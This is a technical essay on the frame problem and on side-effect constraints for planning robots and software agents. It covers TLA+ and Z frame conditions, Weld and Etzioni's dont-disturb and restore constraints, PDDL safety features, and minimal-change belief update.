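Software engineers have written clauses of this kind by hand for decades. In TLA+, Leslie Lamport's specification language, a formula describes a step using unprimed variables for the values before it and primed variables for the values after it. `UNCHANGED v` is short for `v' = v`. For example, a sender may have to wait for an acknowledgment each time it passes data to a receiver. The formula for sending requires the signal lines `rdy` and `ack` to be equal beforehand, gives `val` some new data value,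 flips `rdy`, and ends with `UNCHANGED ack`.

*Specifying Steps in TLA+* describes an algorithm in which one kind of step has the conjunct `i' = i`. If the conjunct is deleted, `i` may take any value after the step, and TLC, the tool that checks TLA+ specifications, stops with an error because there are infinitely many possible next states. Almost all programmers and software engineers expect the deletion to make no difference, since in a programming language a variable keeps its value until a statement changes it. The paper compares the specification without the conjunct to someone saying that he and John ate at Luigi's Trattoria last night and that he then went home to bed, from which nobody would conclude that John spent the night in the restaurant.

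Specifying part of a variable doesn't keep the rest of it unchanged either. If `x` is an array and the formula specifies only `x'[i]`, every other element can change, and so can the set of indices.

`UNCHANGED` inside the description of a step corresponds to a frame axiom, since it states what that kind of step leaves unchanged. To constrain a whole run, TLA+ can put "always" in front of `[A]_v`, which means "either an A step occurs or `v` keeps its value". This gives the conditional inertia clause, in which `v` changes only when A occurs. Replacing A with FALSE rules out any change to `v` and gives the plain inertia clause. The correction for the last step is unnecessary because TLA+ has no finite traces and represents a stopped system as a run that repeats its final state forever.

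Z, an older notation based on set theory, uses the symbol Ξ to state that nothing changes. Bowen's *Z* specifies an ordering system whose state records the stock, the orders, the status of each order and the unused order numbers. An operation that includes ΔState relates the state before it to the state after it. One that includes ΞState also requires every component to be the same in both. Bowen uses Ξ for the error cases. If a clerk tries to invoice an order that is not pending, or that there is too little stock to fill, the system reports the error and its state does not change.

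The successful case changes some components but not others, so Ξ cannot be used there, and Bowen writes `orders' = orders` on a separate line. He warns that it is "all too easy to omit" such a line. He advises checking each component for an equation that fixes its new value, although a missing equation is not always a mistake.

Bowen then joins the successful case and the two error cases with "or". Only one of these cases has to be true of any given step, so the requirement that nothing changes in an error case doesn't interfere with the changes in a successful one, as it does when specifications are joined with "and".

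### "And nothing else"

Programmers commonly specify a procedure by a precondition, which must hold before it runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. In *And nothing else* (1993), Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (the author of the successor state axioms) found that this style causes a range of problems, making specifications long, cumbersome and hard to change, because it has no way to express that a procedure changes only what the specification explicitly says it changes. The journal version of the work is *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (1995).

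Their example is `enrolInCourse`, a procedure that registers a student for a course. Suppose the postcondition requires the student to be on the course list. On the loose reading, any procedure that achieves this is correct, even one that removes all the other students. On the tight reading, the procedure must add the student and change nothing else. Programmers usually intend the tight reading, but ordinary logic gives the loose one. `F delivered` has the same two readings, and the short route is correct only on the loose one.

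The direct way to get the tight reading is to list, for each procedure, the variables it does not change. With $m$ procedures and $n$ variables, this takes on the order of $m \times n$ frame axioms. Anyone who adds a variable to the program then has to add an axiom for nearly every procedure.

A shortcut is to end each specification with one general statement that nothing else changes. This is how the frame conjunction works, and Borgida and his colleagues show what is wrong with it. Say that Ann is taking history and wants to swap it for logic. The natural specification of a swap is the conjunction of two specifications that already exist, one for enrolling and one for dropping:

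- After enrolling, Ann is on the logic list and nothing else has changed. She is therefore still on the history list.
- After dropping, Ann is off the history list and nothing else has changed.

No procedure can satisfy both specifications. Each is fine alone, and without the two "nothing else" statements their conjunction would describe the swap correctly, though only on the loose reading. Borgida and colleagues found the problem especially acute in object-oriented specifications with inheritance, where a subclass routinely inherits a procedure's specification and conjoins further conditions to it. If enrolling a part-time student should also update a fee, "nothing else changes" in the inherited specification forbids the update.

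The same thing happens with temporal task formulas. Suppose one designer writes `F delivered`, another writes `F door_open`, and each adds a frame conjunction before they combine their work. The first conjunction keeps the door closed for the whole run, and the second keeps `delivered` false, so the combination is contradictory. In general, if the two formulas mention the sets $M_1$ and $M_2$, conjoining the finished specifications leaves only $M_1 \cap M_2$ free, whereas a frame conjunction computed from $\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$ leaves $M_1 \cup M_2$ free, as the designers intended. The designers therefore have to add the frame conjunction once, at the end, and recompute it whenever they add a task.

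### Listing what may alter each variable

Borgida and colleagues repair the problem by organizing the statements by variable instead of by procedure. For each variable, a change axiom lists everything that may alter it. In the course example, with $enrolled'$ for the value afterwards, the axiom is

$$\neg\big(enrolled(s,c) \leftrightarrow enrolled'(s,c)\big) \;\rightarrow\; enrol(s,c) \vee drop(s,c)$$

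A student's place on a course changes only if somebody enrolls the student in that course or drops the student from it. For Ann's swap, the first action explains the change to the logic list and the second explains the change to the history list. No other change has an explanation, so none occurs. The swap now has its tight reading without contradiction.

Each of the $n$ variables has one change axiom, although the axiom's list of procedures can be long if many procedures alter the variable. A new variable needs one new axiom. A new procedure requires changes to the axioms of the variables it alters, and if the programmer forgets one of these changes, the specification contradicts itself whenever the procedure runs. A checking tool can find this contradiction, so it is better than a silent error.

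The idea comes from AI, where it is called explanation closure. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, introduces it with a room that contains a man, a robot and a cat. The man walks from one place to another, and the robot carries a box with the cat in it. Only painting or dyeing could have changed the cat's colour, and nobody painted or dyed anything, so the cat's colour is unchanged. The argument requires no frame axiom about walking or carrying, but it does require complete knowledge of what everyone in the room did, so Schubert offers the method for worlds with fully specified actions.

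Reiter's successor state axioms combine explanation closure with the effects of actions. Suppose $\gamma^+$ and $\gamma^-$, the conditions for making a fact $F$ true and false, never hold together. The effect axioms are $\gamma^+ \rightarrow F'$ and $\gamma^- \rightarrow \neg F'$. The closure axioms are $\neg F \wedge F' \rightarrow \gamma^+$ and $F \wedge \neg F' \rightarrow \gamma^-$. Together, these four formulas are equivalent to the successor state axiom $F' \leftrightarrow \gamma^+ \vee (F \wedge \neg\gamma^-)$.

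A change axiom has the form of a conditional inertia clause, so a designer can also use one to constrain the robot, by listing the actions through which it may change each proposition. The list for `door_open` might contain `open_door` and `close_door`, and the list for `vase_intact` would be empty. These lists do not refer to any task, so designers can combine tasks freely. But a person has to decide what belongs on each list, whereas a program can write the frame conjunction.

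In 2015, Meyer's *Framing the frame problem (new paper)* counted framing among the most vexing open problems of program verification and argued that it should be automatic so that programmers can spend their effort on more interesting properties. In his method, a tool infers from each routine's postcondition what the routine may change, so nobody has to write frame specifications. A second analysis computes what the code actually changes.

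### What counts as a mention

Any method that reads the exemption set off a formula depends on how somebody happened to write the formula. Compare `F delivered` with

`F delivered ∧ (vase_intact ∨ ¬vase_intact)`

The added part is a tautology, so the same traces satisfy both formulas. But the second formula mentions `vase_intact`, so its frame conjunction has no clause for the vase, and the specification allows the robot to break it. Equivalent task formulas can therefore yield specifications that are not equivalent once the frame conjunctions are added.

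A designer may write that tautology by accident. Someone working through the cases might write `F(delivered ∧ vase_intact) ∨ F(delivered ∧ ¬vase_intact)`, which is equivalent to `F delivered` but mentions `vase_intact` and so allows its value to change. Programs that fill in templates or merge formulas can also leave in propositions that don't affect the formula's truth value. Conversely, a tool that simplifies a formula may remove the only mention of a proposition, which then has to keep its value.

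Exempting only the propositions on which the formula's truth depends fixes this problem. *Propositional Independence* (Lang, Liberatore and Marquis, 2011) studies the difference between syntactic and semantic dependence in formulas without temporal operators. A formula depends syntactically on every variable that occurs in it. It is semantically independent of a variable if some equivalent formula does not contain that variable. For example, $a \wedge (b \vee \neg b)$ depends syntactically on $b$ but is semantically independent of it, because the formula is equivalent to $a$. Equivalent formulas always depend semantically on the same variables, even though their frame conjunctions can differ.

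To test whether a formula depends on $b$, Lang and colleagues replace $b$ by *true* throughout, then by *false*, and check whether the two results are equivalent. Here both are equivalent to $a$, so the formula does not depend on $b$. They also describe two methods of belief update that rely on semantic dependence. Both find the variables on which the new information depends, forget those variables in the old beliefs, and keep everything that the old beliefs imply about the other variables.

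This test does not work for temporal formulas, because a proposition can have different values at different steps. For example, `F door_open ∧ F ¬door_open` requires the door to be open at some step and closed at another. Replacing `door_open` by *true* makes the second half false, and replacing it by *false* makes the first half false. Both results are equivalent to *false*, so the test detects no dependence on `door_open`. But whether a run satisfies the original formula depends entirely on the door.

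A test that does work replaces the proposition $q$ in $\varphi$ with a fresh one, $q'$, that occurs nowhere else, giving $\varphi[q'/q]$. A trace that assigns values to both $q$ and $q'$ then amounts to two traces that agree on everything except $q$. So $\varphi$ depends on $q$ exactly when $\varphi \wedge \neg\varphi[q'/q]$ is satisfiable, meaning that at least one trace makes it true. For `F door_open`, one such trace has `door_open` true at some step and its copy false at every step. No such trace exists for the formula with the vase tautology.

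### The cost of testing for dependence

A program can find the propositions that occur in a formula by reading through it once, but finding those on which the formula semantically depends is harder. Lang and colleagues prove that testing whether a formula without temporal operators is independent of a variable is coNP-complete, as hard as testing whether a formula is a tautology. If a variable $x$ does not occur in a formula $\psi$, then $\psi \wedge x$ depends on $x$ exactly when $\psi$ is satisfiable, so a fast test for dependence would also be a fast test for satisfiability. Finding all the variables on which a formula depends takes one such test for each variable in it. For some restricted classes, such as conjunctions of clauses with at most two literals each, the tests take polynomial time.

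By the same argument, deciding dependence for LTL is as hard as LTL satisfiability, which is PSPACE-complete. Problems in PSPACE need only polynomial memory, but the known algorithms for the hardest of them take exponential time. *On complexity of propositional Linear-time Temporal Logic with finitely many variables* (2017) shows, by modifying the original hardness proof, that satisfiability remains PSPACE-complete for formulas with a single proposition, so a small vocabulary does not lower the worst-case complexity. De Giacomo and Vardi place satisfiability on finite traces in the same class.

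These are worst cases, and formulas as short as the robot's can be tested quickly. A planner that has already translated the task formula into an automaton can also use the automaton to check whether the formula is independent of $q$. It first reduces the automaton to the smallest deterministic one, which has exactly one next state for each state and label. The formula is independent of $q$ if adding $q$ to a label, or removing it, never changes the next state. The smallest automaton for the formula with the vase tautology is the two-state automaton for `F delivered`, and whether it moves to "done" depends only on `delivered`.

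Testing for semantic dependence can still exempt too many propositions. Suppose a designer adds `door_open → F ¬door_open` to the task, which requires the robot to ensure that a door open at the start is closed at some later point. If the door is closed in the robot's initial state, the addition requires nothing. But the formula still depends on `door_open`, so the door becomes exempt and the robot may open it. Fixing the initial label before running the test removes this case, because the addition is then true whatever happens to the door afterwards.

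An idle mention may also indicate a mistake by the designer. Somebody who wrote `vase_intact` into a task formula probably wanted something for the vase, and if the formula doesn't depend on it, an automatic repair hides the mistake. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* treats such a formula as a defect to report. It calls a specification inherently vacuous if some change turns it into a simpler equivalent one, and this is true of any formula with an idle proposition. The usual sanity checks look for specifications that nothing can satisfy, that everything satisfies or that no strategy can realize. The formula with the vase tautology passes the first two, and it passes the third whenever `F delivered` does, so only a vacuity check would alert the designer.

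## Constraints against causing a change and constraints to undo it

A frame conjunction treats all unmentioned propositions alike. It forbids the robot to open the back door for even a single step, just as it forbids breaking the vase. Most people would want the vase left alone but would accept the door being opened if it is closed again afterwards. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives planners two separate constraints, `dont-disturb` for cases like the vase and `restore` for cases like the door.

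Their title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, which takes priority over obeying orders. Their main example is a "softbot", or software robot, that deletes irreplaceable documents when someone asks it to bring disk use below 90%. They considered giving the agent a utility function over states of the world, but the agent would then have to look for the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every plan. Their agent instead accepts any plan that reaches the goal and meets the constraints. They assume that the agent knows the initial state completely, its actions have predictable effects, and nothing else changes the world.

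### Only new violations count

Let $C$ be a logical sentence, possibly with variables, and let $W_0$ describe the world before the plan and $W_j$ the world after its $j$-th action. An instance $C\theta$ puts particular objects in place of the variables. A plan of $n$ actions satisfies `dont-disturb(C)` if, for every instance and every $j$ from 1 to $n$,

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta$$

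Any instance of $C$ that holds at the start must therefore hold after every action, while an instance that is false at the start imposes no requirement. In one of Weld and Etzioni's examples, $C$ requires that nobody else can read Gore's files. If Gore's `.plan` file is already readable by others, the agent may leave it that way, but it must not make any other file readable. An ordinary constraint that $C$ always holds would be false at step 0 because of that one file.

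Weld and Etzioni also say in words that none of the agent's actions may make $C$ false, which is slightly stricter than their definition. Suppose the back door is open at the start and the constraint is `dont-disturb(¬door_open)`. A robot that closes the door and later reopens it has made `¬door_open` false by its own action, but the definition permits this because the door was initially open.

### Why the constraints never contradict each other

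Any set of `dont-disturb` constraints is mutually consistent, because an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all. Ordinary constraints on behaviour can contradict each other, as `G door_open` and `G ¬door_open` do, and detecting such conflicts is undecidable in general for constraints in first-order logic. The difference matters if several people write constraints for the same agent. However, constraints that are consistent with each other can still make a task impossible, as the frame conjunction for `F delivered` does.

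`dont-disturb(P ∧ ¬P)` is legal even though `P ∧ ¬P` can never be true, because the constraint doesn't require the agent to make it true. Weld and Etzioni interpret it as a ban on changing the truth value of any instance of `P`, which is inertia for `P`. This result requires treating the conjuncts separately, as `dont-disturb(P)` and `dont-disturb(¬P)`. If `P` is true at the start, `dont-disturb(P)` keeps it true, and if it is false, `dont-disturb(¬P)` keeps it false.

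The formal definition, applied to the whole sentence, instead allows every plan, even one that changes `P` at every step, because no consistent $W_0$ implies a contradiction and the condition after "if" is therefore never met. The same problem can affect sentences that aren't contradictions. The robot's door is closed at the start, so `vase_intact ∧ door_open` is false, and under the definition `dont-disturb(vase_intact ∧ door_open)` does not protect the vase. Taking the conjuncts separately fits Weld and Etzioni's planner better, because the planner works with a conjunction of clauses, and an effect that makes any clause false makes the whole conjunction false. A designer can avoid the problem by writing a separate constraint for each conjunct.

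If every unmentioned proposition has a pair of these constraints, `dont-disturb` amounts to the frame conjunction. Weld and Etzioni use it more sparingly. Someone lists the few things that matter, and the constraints then apply to every task the agent receives. Nobody has to rewrite them for each task, but the list can still be incomplete.

### The planner's test

The planner works backwards from the goal, adding actions that achieve what is still missing. Before it adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects $E$ with each constraint $C$. A function called `violation` returns the condition under which $E$ would make $C$ false. For example, if $E$ makes `P` false and $C$ is `P ∨ Q`, the condition is `¬Q`. If the function returns *false*, there is no conflict. Otherwise the planner has four possible responses:

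- Disavow: if $E$ was already true in the initial state, add the action anyway.
- Confront: if the action has the effect $E$ only when some condition $S$ holds, add the action along with a new subgoal, that $S$ be false when the agent takes it.
- Evade: add the action along with a subgoal which ensures that the condition returned by `violation` is false afterwards.
- Refuse: leave the action out and look for another way to achieve the subgoal.

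Weld and Etzioni illustrate this with a softbot that has to free disk space and may delete only files that have a copy on tape:

`dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))`

The planner considers the command `rm paper.tex`, after which `paper.tex` is no longer a file. The function returns `¬written.to.tape(paper.tex)`, so the deletion violates the constraint if there is no copy on tape. The planner cannot disavow the effect, because `paper.tex` exists at the start, and cannot confront it, because `rm` deletes the file unconditionally. It can evade the problem by copying `paper.tex` to tape first, or refuse to delete the file.

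The rule for disavowing, at least as Weld and Etzioni state it, can permit a violation of the constraint. Suppose the goal also requires a blank tape. The planner copies `paper.tex` to tape, deletes it from the disk, and then considers erasing the tape. Erasing would make it true that `paper.tex` is not on tape. Because this was already true in the initial state, the planner disavows the effect, and both copies are lost. This violates the definition, since the constraint held for `paper.tex` at the start. The planner should disavow an effect only if that instance of $C$ was false at the start.

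With `dont-disturb(vase_intact)`, the planner has to reject crossing the hall, because the vase is intact at the start and crossing breaks it no matter what the robot does first. The planner then tries the back passage. If the robot broke the vase only at full speed, the planner could confront the effect by making the robot slow down first.

Each call to `violation` takes time proportional to $e \cdot c$, where $e$ is the number of literals in the action's effects and $c$ the number in the constraint. Refusing takes constant time, disavowing takes time linear in the size of the initial state, and confronting takes time linear in the size of $S$. Evading takes as long as working out what must be true before the action for the subgoal to hold after it. The effect on the whole search is harder to predict, because refusing leaves fewer plans to consider, but the planner may have to search much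 deeper to find a safe one, or may never halt.

### Cleaning up afterwards

`restore(C)` applies only to the end of the plan. For a goal $G$ and every instance of $C$, it requires

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } \big(W_n \models C\theta \;\text{ or }\; G \models \neg C\theta\big)$$

With `restore(compressed(f))`, an agent may uncompress files to search them but has to compress them again, unless the goal requires a file to be uncompressed. These constraints are also consistent with each other, for much the same reason as before.

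The exception for goals covers only changes that the goal logically implies. Delivering the cup takes it out of the kitchen, but `delivered` logically implies `¬cup_in_kitchen` only if there is an axiom that a cup in the study is not in the kitchen. Weld and Etzioni exclude such axioms to keep planning simple, so every successful delivery violates `restore(cup_in_kitchen)` as defined. The planner still delivers the cup because it plans in two phases.

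In the first phase, the planner finds a plan that reaches the goal and meets the `dont-disturb` constraints, ignoring tidiness. In the second, it applies the `violation` test for the `restore` constraints to each action in the plan. If an action undoes something that was true at the start, the planner adds a clean-up goal to make it true again, and extends the plan to achieve these goals. It also tests the actions it adds, since wiping a counter may put crumbs on a clean floor. If it runs out of ways to achieve a clean-up goal, it abandons that goal and moves to the next.

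Weld and Etzioni point out that this can fail when either of two actions would achieve the goal but one makes a mess that nothing can clean up. If the first phase happens to choose that action, the second phase abandons the clean-up goal, although the other action would have made no mess. Under `restore(vase_intact)`, for example, a first phase that looks for the shortest plan sends the robot across the hall, which breaks the vase, and the second phase finds no action that repairs it. The planner could reconsider the first phase, but it might then have to search through every way of reaching the goal.

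They report that the problem did not arise in the cases they investigated, such as searching old mail files and compressing them again. They attribute this partly to the reversibility of most actions in software and in kitchens, which reachability clauses make a requirement. They also conjecture that planners can usually achieve clean-up goals one at a time, in any order, without undoing earlier ones. In that case, the extra work grows only linearly with the length of the original plan.

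### Which constraint gives way

Weld and Etzioni rank `dont-disturb` above the goal and the goal above `restore`. If the softbot can free disk space only by deleting valuable files, it should refuse the request. If it can carry out the request only by leaving a file uncompressed, it should go ahead. The designer therefore decides which changes justify refusing a task.

If somebody blocks the back passage, the robot leaves the cup in the kitchen under `dont-disturb(vase_intact)`, but under `restore(vase_intact)` it crosses the hall and breaks the vase. `restore` is a sensible constraint for the door but a poor one for the vase. The ranking doesn't settle every case, since whether breaking the vase is acceptable depends on the goal. Weld and Etzioni list such trade-offs among their open questions, along with resources that a task uses up and whether an agent should tidy up after other people.

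### Both constraints in temporal logic

For a proposition $p$, the strict constraint in both directions is

$$(p \rightarrow \mathsf{G}p) \wedge (\neg p \rightarrow \mathsf{G}\neg p)$$

evaluated at the start of the trace. This is equivalent to $(\mathsf{G}p) \vee (\mathsf{G}\neg p)$, the meaning of the inertia clause, and it needs no correction for the last step because it contains no next operator. The restoration clause is

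$$(p \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}p) \wedge (\neg p \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}\neg p)$$

also evaluated at the start. On a finite trace, $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}p$ means that $p$ holds at the last step. On an infinite one, it means that from some step on, $p$ holds forever.

The meaning of a restoration clause depends on both its operators and the step at which it is evaluated. The formula $p \rightarrow \mathsf{F}p$ is a tautology, because $\mathsf{F}$ includes the present step. Putting $\mathsf{G}$ in front of the whole restoration clause turns it back into the strict constraint that $p$ never changes, because if $p$ were true at one step and false at another, the trace would have to end with $p$ both true and false.

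The designer wants the vase to stay whole and the door to stay closed, so the table uses one direction of each constraint. In the last column, the robot takes a tenth step to close the door just after it passes through.

| Constraint | Short route | Long route, door left open | Long route, door closed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| `vase_intact → G vase_intact` | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| `vase_intact → F G vase_intact` | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
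| `¬door_open → G ¬door_open` | satisfied | violated | violated |
| `¬door_open → F G ¬door_open` | satisfied | violated | satisfied |

The strict constraint on the door rules out the long route whether or not the robot closes the door again. The restoring constraint allows the ten-step version, in which the robot closes it. For the vase, the two constraints give the same results because no action repairs it. With the strict constraint on the vase and the restoring constraint on the door, the robot takes the long route and closes the door behind it.

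A plain conjunction loses the ranking because it requires the task formula and all the constraints to hold together. A planner can recover the ranking by first searching for a plan that satisfies everything. If there is none, it can drop restoration clauses, and if the strict constraints still rule out the task, it can refuse it.

Restoration can also undo the task itself. If the designer extends `F delivered` with a restoration clause for every unmentioned proposition, a robot that can return to the kitchen could satisfy the whole formula by delivering the cup and then taking it back there. Weld and Etzioni's goals don't have this problem because they describe the end of the plan. In temporal logic, `F(Last ∧ delivered)` prevents it by requiring `delivered` to hold at the last step.

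### What later planning languages kept

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a standard input format for planners. Weld was on the committee that wrote its 1998 manual, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues' *PDDL*. The manual includes a `:safety` field, with the same example about files on tape. It repeats that the agent need only avoid creating new violations, but it lets a plan violate a constraint midway if the constraint is true again at the end. This makes `:safety` closer to `restore`, except that `:safety` takes priority over the goal. The manual also states that no safety constraint may be false at the end, which contradicts its remark that a file readable at the start can stay readable. The feature was not widely adopted, and Planning.wiki, a reference site, rates planners' support for it as poor or nonexistent.

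The PUCCINI planner, described in *Leap Before You Look*, has a "hands-off" annotation that forbids the agent to change a given fluent. Without such an annotation, a softbot asked to find the file named `paper.tex` could instead rename another file to `paper.tex`.

PDDL3, which Gerevini and Long (2005) set out in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, uses ordinary temporal constraints instead. `(always φ)` requires φ in every state, including the initial one, and `(at end φ)` requires it in the final state. The exemption for violations that already exist is gone, but a designer can rebuild it with the deadline operator `within`. When plans count time in steps, `(within 0 φ)` is true exactly if φ holds at the start, so `dont-disturb(C)` becomes

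`(or (within 0 (not C)) (always C))`

and replacing `always` with `at end` gives `restore(C)`, apart from its exception for goals.

PDDL3 also has preferences, which a plan may violate for a penalty. In one of Gerevini and Long's examples, the preference is for all trucks to be clean and back at their starting places at the end. This is `restore` with a numerical penalty instead of a rank. If the penalty is 1 for each of the robot's steps and more than 1 for an open door, the best plan that leaves the vase intact takes ten steps. The robot prefers this plan to the short route only if the penalty for a broken vase is more than 6.

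Planners commonly handle these constraints by translating them into ordinary planning problems. For an `always` constraint, one method in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) first checks the initial state and declares the problem unsolvable if the constraint is false there. Otherwise it gives every action a new precondition, the weakest condition under which the constraint will hold after the action. It computes this condition by replacing each fact in the constraint with the right-hand side of what is in effect Reiter's successor state axiom. For `rm paper.tex` and the tape constraint, the new precondition is that `paper.tex` must be on tape, the same condition that Weld and Etzioni's planner reaches by evading. For crossing the hall and `vase_intact`, the new precondition is *false*, so the robot can never cross.

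Zaman and Neary found that each constraint they added increased the median translation time by only about 30 to 80 milliseconds.

Avoid conditions are a special case of these constraints. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) defines an avoid condition as a formula φ without temporal operators that must be false in every state of the plan, including the initial state. In temporal logic, this is $\mathsf{G}\neg\varphi$. For the vase, φ is `¬vase_intact`. The simplest method is to discard any state where φ is true, but the search can still waste a lot of time in states where φ is false even though every path to the goal makes it true. The paper's planners learn to recognize such states in advance.

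On 573 solvable problems, when any valid plan would do, discarding states solved 271 and the best predictive method solved 279. Adding ¬φ to every action's preconditions solved only 43, mainly because the formulas became too large. The predictive methods helped much more on 290 problems that had no acceptable plan. Discarding states proved 83 of these unsolvable, and the best predictive method proved 139. This difference matters for an agent whose safety constraints outrank its goal, because it has to be able to detect when it should refuse. The problems were designed to make the avoid condition matter, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

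Researchers now also use PDDL3 constraints to train language models as planners. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) treats them as hard rules, for example that nothing may ever be placed on a fragile block. In *SLoSa*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) train a model with rewards from a program that checks its plans. A plan that can be carried out but violates a safety constraint scores between −0.6 and −0.4, a safe plan that misses the goal scores between −0.3 and −0.1, and a successful plan scores 1. An unsafe plan that reaches the goal therefore scores worse than a safe one that doesn't, as in Weld and Etzioni's ranking, although there is no lower rank for tidiness. After training, models with 4 to 14 billion parameters produced successful plans for 70.5% to 76% of the PDDL tasks. Training alone doesn't guarantee a successful plan, and Xu and colleagues also run the checking program when the robot plans,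 so that the model can revise plans the program rejects.

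## Minimal-change semantics taken from belief update

Weld and Etzioni's constraints require someone to decide beforehand which propositions the robot must leave alone and which it must restore. Minimal-change semantics needs no such list, because it allows the robot to change only what it cannot avoid changing. The exact meaning of this restriction comes from research on belief update, which studies how a reasoner's beliefs should change when it learns that the world has changed.

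### Update and revision

If a formula expresses what a reasoner believes, then its models, the states in which it is true, are the states the reasoner considers possible. In *Belief Update within Propositional Fragments*, Creignou, Ktari and Papini (2018) distinguish belief revision, which takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same, from belief update, which takes in information about a change in the world.

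In their example, the reasoner knows that object A is on a table but doesn't know whether object B is. If a state is the set of objects on the table, the possible states are {A} and {A, B}. Somebody then sends a robot into the room to make sure at least one object is off the table, so the state afterwards must be {A}, {B} or the empty set.

Revision selects the states closest to the old beliefs as a whole. The state {A} was already possible, so revision concludes that A is on the table and B is not. Update considers each possible starting state separately. If the state was {A}, the robot had nothing to do. If it was {A, B}, the robot removed one object, leaving {A} or {B}. Update therefore correctly keeps both {A} and {B} as possibilities, since the robot may have removed A. Revision would be correct if no robot had gone in and a witness had reported that one of the objects was never on the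 table.

When the reasoner knows the starting state completely, as the cup-carrying robot does, the two methods coincide.

### The possible models approach

Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning about Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, measures the distance between two states by their symmetric difference $I \triangle J$, the set of propositions that are true in exactly one of them. To update beliefs $\psi$ by new information $\mu$, take each model $I$ of $\psi$ and keep the models $J$ of $\mu$ for which no other model $K$ of $\mu$ has

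$$K \triangle I \subset J \triangle I$$

The states kept for all the different $I$ together make up the updated beliefs.

*The Rise and Fall of Semantic Rule Updates Based on SE-Models* (Slota and Leite, 2013) gives the example of updating $p \wedge (q \leftrightarrow r)$ by $q \vee r$. The old beliefs have two models, {p} and {p, q, r}. The table compares {p} with every model of $q \vee r$.

| Model of q ∨ r | Difference from {p} | Kept |
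|---|---|---|
| {p, q} | {q} | yes |
| {p, r} | {r} | yes |
| {p, q, r} | {q, r} | no |
| {q} | {p, q} | no |
| {r} | {p, r} | no |
| {q, r} | {p, q, r} | no |

The second model, {p, q, r}, already satisfies $q \vee r$, so it stays unchanged. The result is {p, q}, {p, r} and {p, q, r}, the models of $p \wedge (q \vee r)$. The updated belief set retains $p$ but loses the belief that $q$ and $r$ have the same truth value.

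Winslett's main example is a living room with two ventilation ducts in the floor. A television stands on one duct and a bird cage on the other, so the room is stuffy. A magazine and a newspaper lie on the floor. Aunt Agatha asks her household robot to move the television to the floor. Every outcome must satisfy certain protected formulas, including the rules that an object on a duct blocks it and that the room is stuffy exactly when both ducts are blocked.

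There are six minimal outcomes. In the one we would expect, everything else stays where it is and the room becomes less stuffy. In another, the newspaper moves onto the free duct and the room stays stuffy. This outcome changes the newspaper's position but not the stuffiness, and the expected one does the reverse, so neither set of changes contains the other.

Closeness can also be measured by counting changed propositions, an approach Creignou and colleagues trace to Forbus's *Introducing Actions into Qualitative Simulation* (1989). A state with the fewest changes is also minimal by inclusion, but not every inclusion-minimal state has the fewest changes. In Agatha's room, counting eliminates the three outcomes in which the bird cage moves, since each changes six facts. The expected outcome and the one with the newspaper on the duct each change four, so both remain.

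Winslett removes the unwanted outcomes by minimizing changes of position before changes in blockage and stuffiness, which leaves only the expected outcome. Without this ordering, a robot that treated minimal change as a rule of conduct could cover the vent with a newspaper to keep the room as stuffy as before. Winslett also concedes that the results depend on the language used to describe the world, so a different choice of propositions can change which outcome is minimal.

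### The postulates of Katsuno and Mendelzon

Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed eight postulates that any method of update should satisfy. In words:

1. The updated beliefs imply the new information.
2. If the old beliefs already imply the new information, they stay the same.
3. If the old beliefs and the new information are each consistent, so is the result.
4. Replacing either formula with an equivalent one makes no difference.
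5. If $\varphi$ happens to hold in some outcome of updating by $\mu$, then that outcome is also an outcome of updating by $\mu \wedge \varphi$.
6. If updating by $\mu_1$ ensures $\mu_2$ and updating by $\mu_2$ ensures $\mu_1$, the two updates give the same result.
7. If the starting state is completely known, an outcome of updating by $\mu_1$ that is also an outcome of updating by $\mu_2$ is an outcome of updating by $\mu_1 \vee \mu_2$.
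8. Updating a disjunction of beliefs gives the same result as updating each disjunct and joining the results with "or".

Revision violates the eighth postulate. In the table example, revising {A} and {A, B} separately and pooling the results gives {A} and {B}, but revising them together gives only {A}.

Katsuno and Mendelzon also proved that a method satisfies all eight postulates exactly when it updates each state by selecting the closest models of the new information. Closeness is given by a partial order of all states, one for each starting state, in which the starting state itself is strictly closest. Winslett's inclusion order meets this condition. Counting does too, and it also satisfies a ninth postulate, which corresponds to orders in which any two states are comparable. Inclusion leaves many pairs incomparable, including the two outcomes in Agatha's room.

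Reasoning with these definitions is computationally hard. Slota and Leite cite a proof that deciding whether the updated beliefs imply a given formula is $\Pi_2^P$-complete, one level above tautology testing in the polynomial hierarchy. To refute such an implication, a program must find an outcome in which the formula is false and show that no other outcome is closer to the start.

Treating each action as a belief update also makes planning computationally harder. In the web-service problems studied in *Message-Based Web Service Composition, Integrity Constraints, and Planning under Uncertainty* (Hoffmann, Bertoli and colleagues, 2014), even checking that a sequence of actions is a plan is $\Pi_2^P$-complete, while the same check is coNP-complete for ordinary planning with an uncertain initial state. Hoffmann and colleagues reduce the complexity to coNP-complete by restricting how actions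 and constraints are written, so that an action changes only facts about objects it has created.

### Minimal change over runs

To use the idea for tasks, we compare runs of the robot instead of possible states of the world. The change set of a run $\pi$ from $s_0$ to $s_n$ is

$$D(\pi) = L(s_0) \,\triangle\, L(s_n)$$

A run $\pi$ is acceptable if it satisfies the task formula $\varphi$ and no available run that satisfies $\varphi$ has a change set strictly contained in $\pi$'s change set, $D(\pi)$. The counting version instead requires that no such run have a change set with fewer elements than $D(\pi)$.

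Here the robot's actions rule out impossible states, as Winslett's protected formulas do. Updating the robot's initial label by `delivered` alone would change only `delivered`, so the cup would be in the kitchen and the study at once. No run ends in such a state, so the comparison never includes one.

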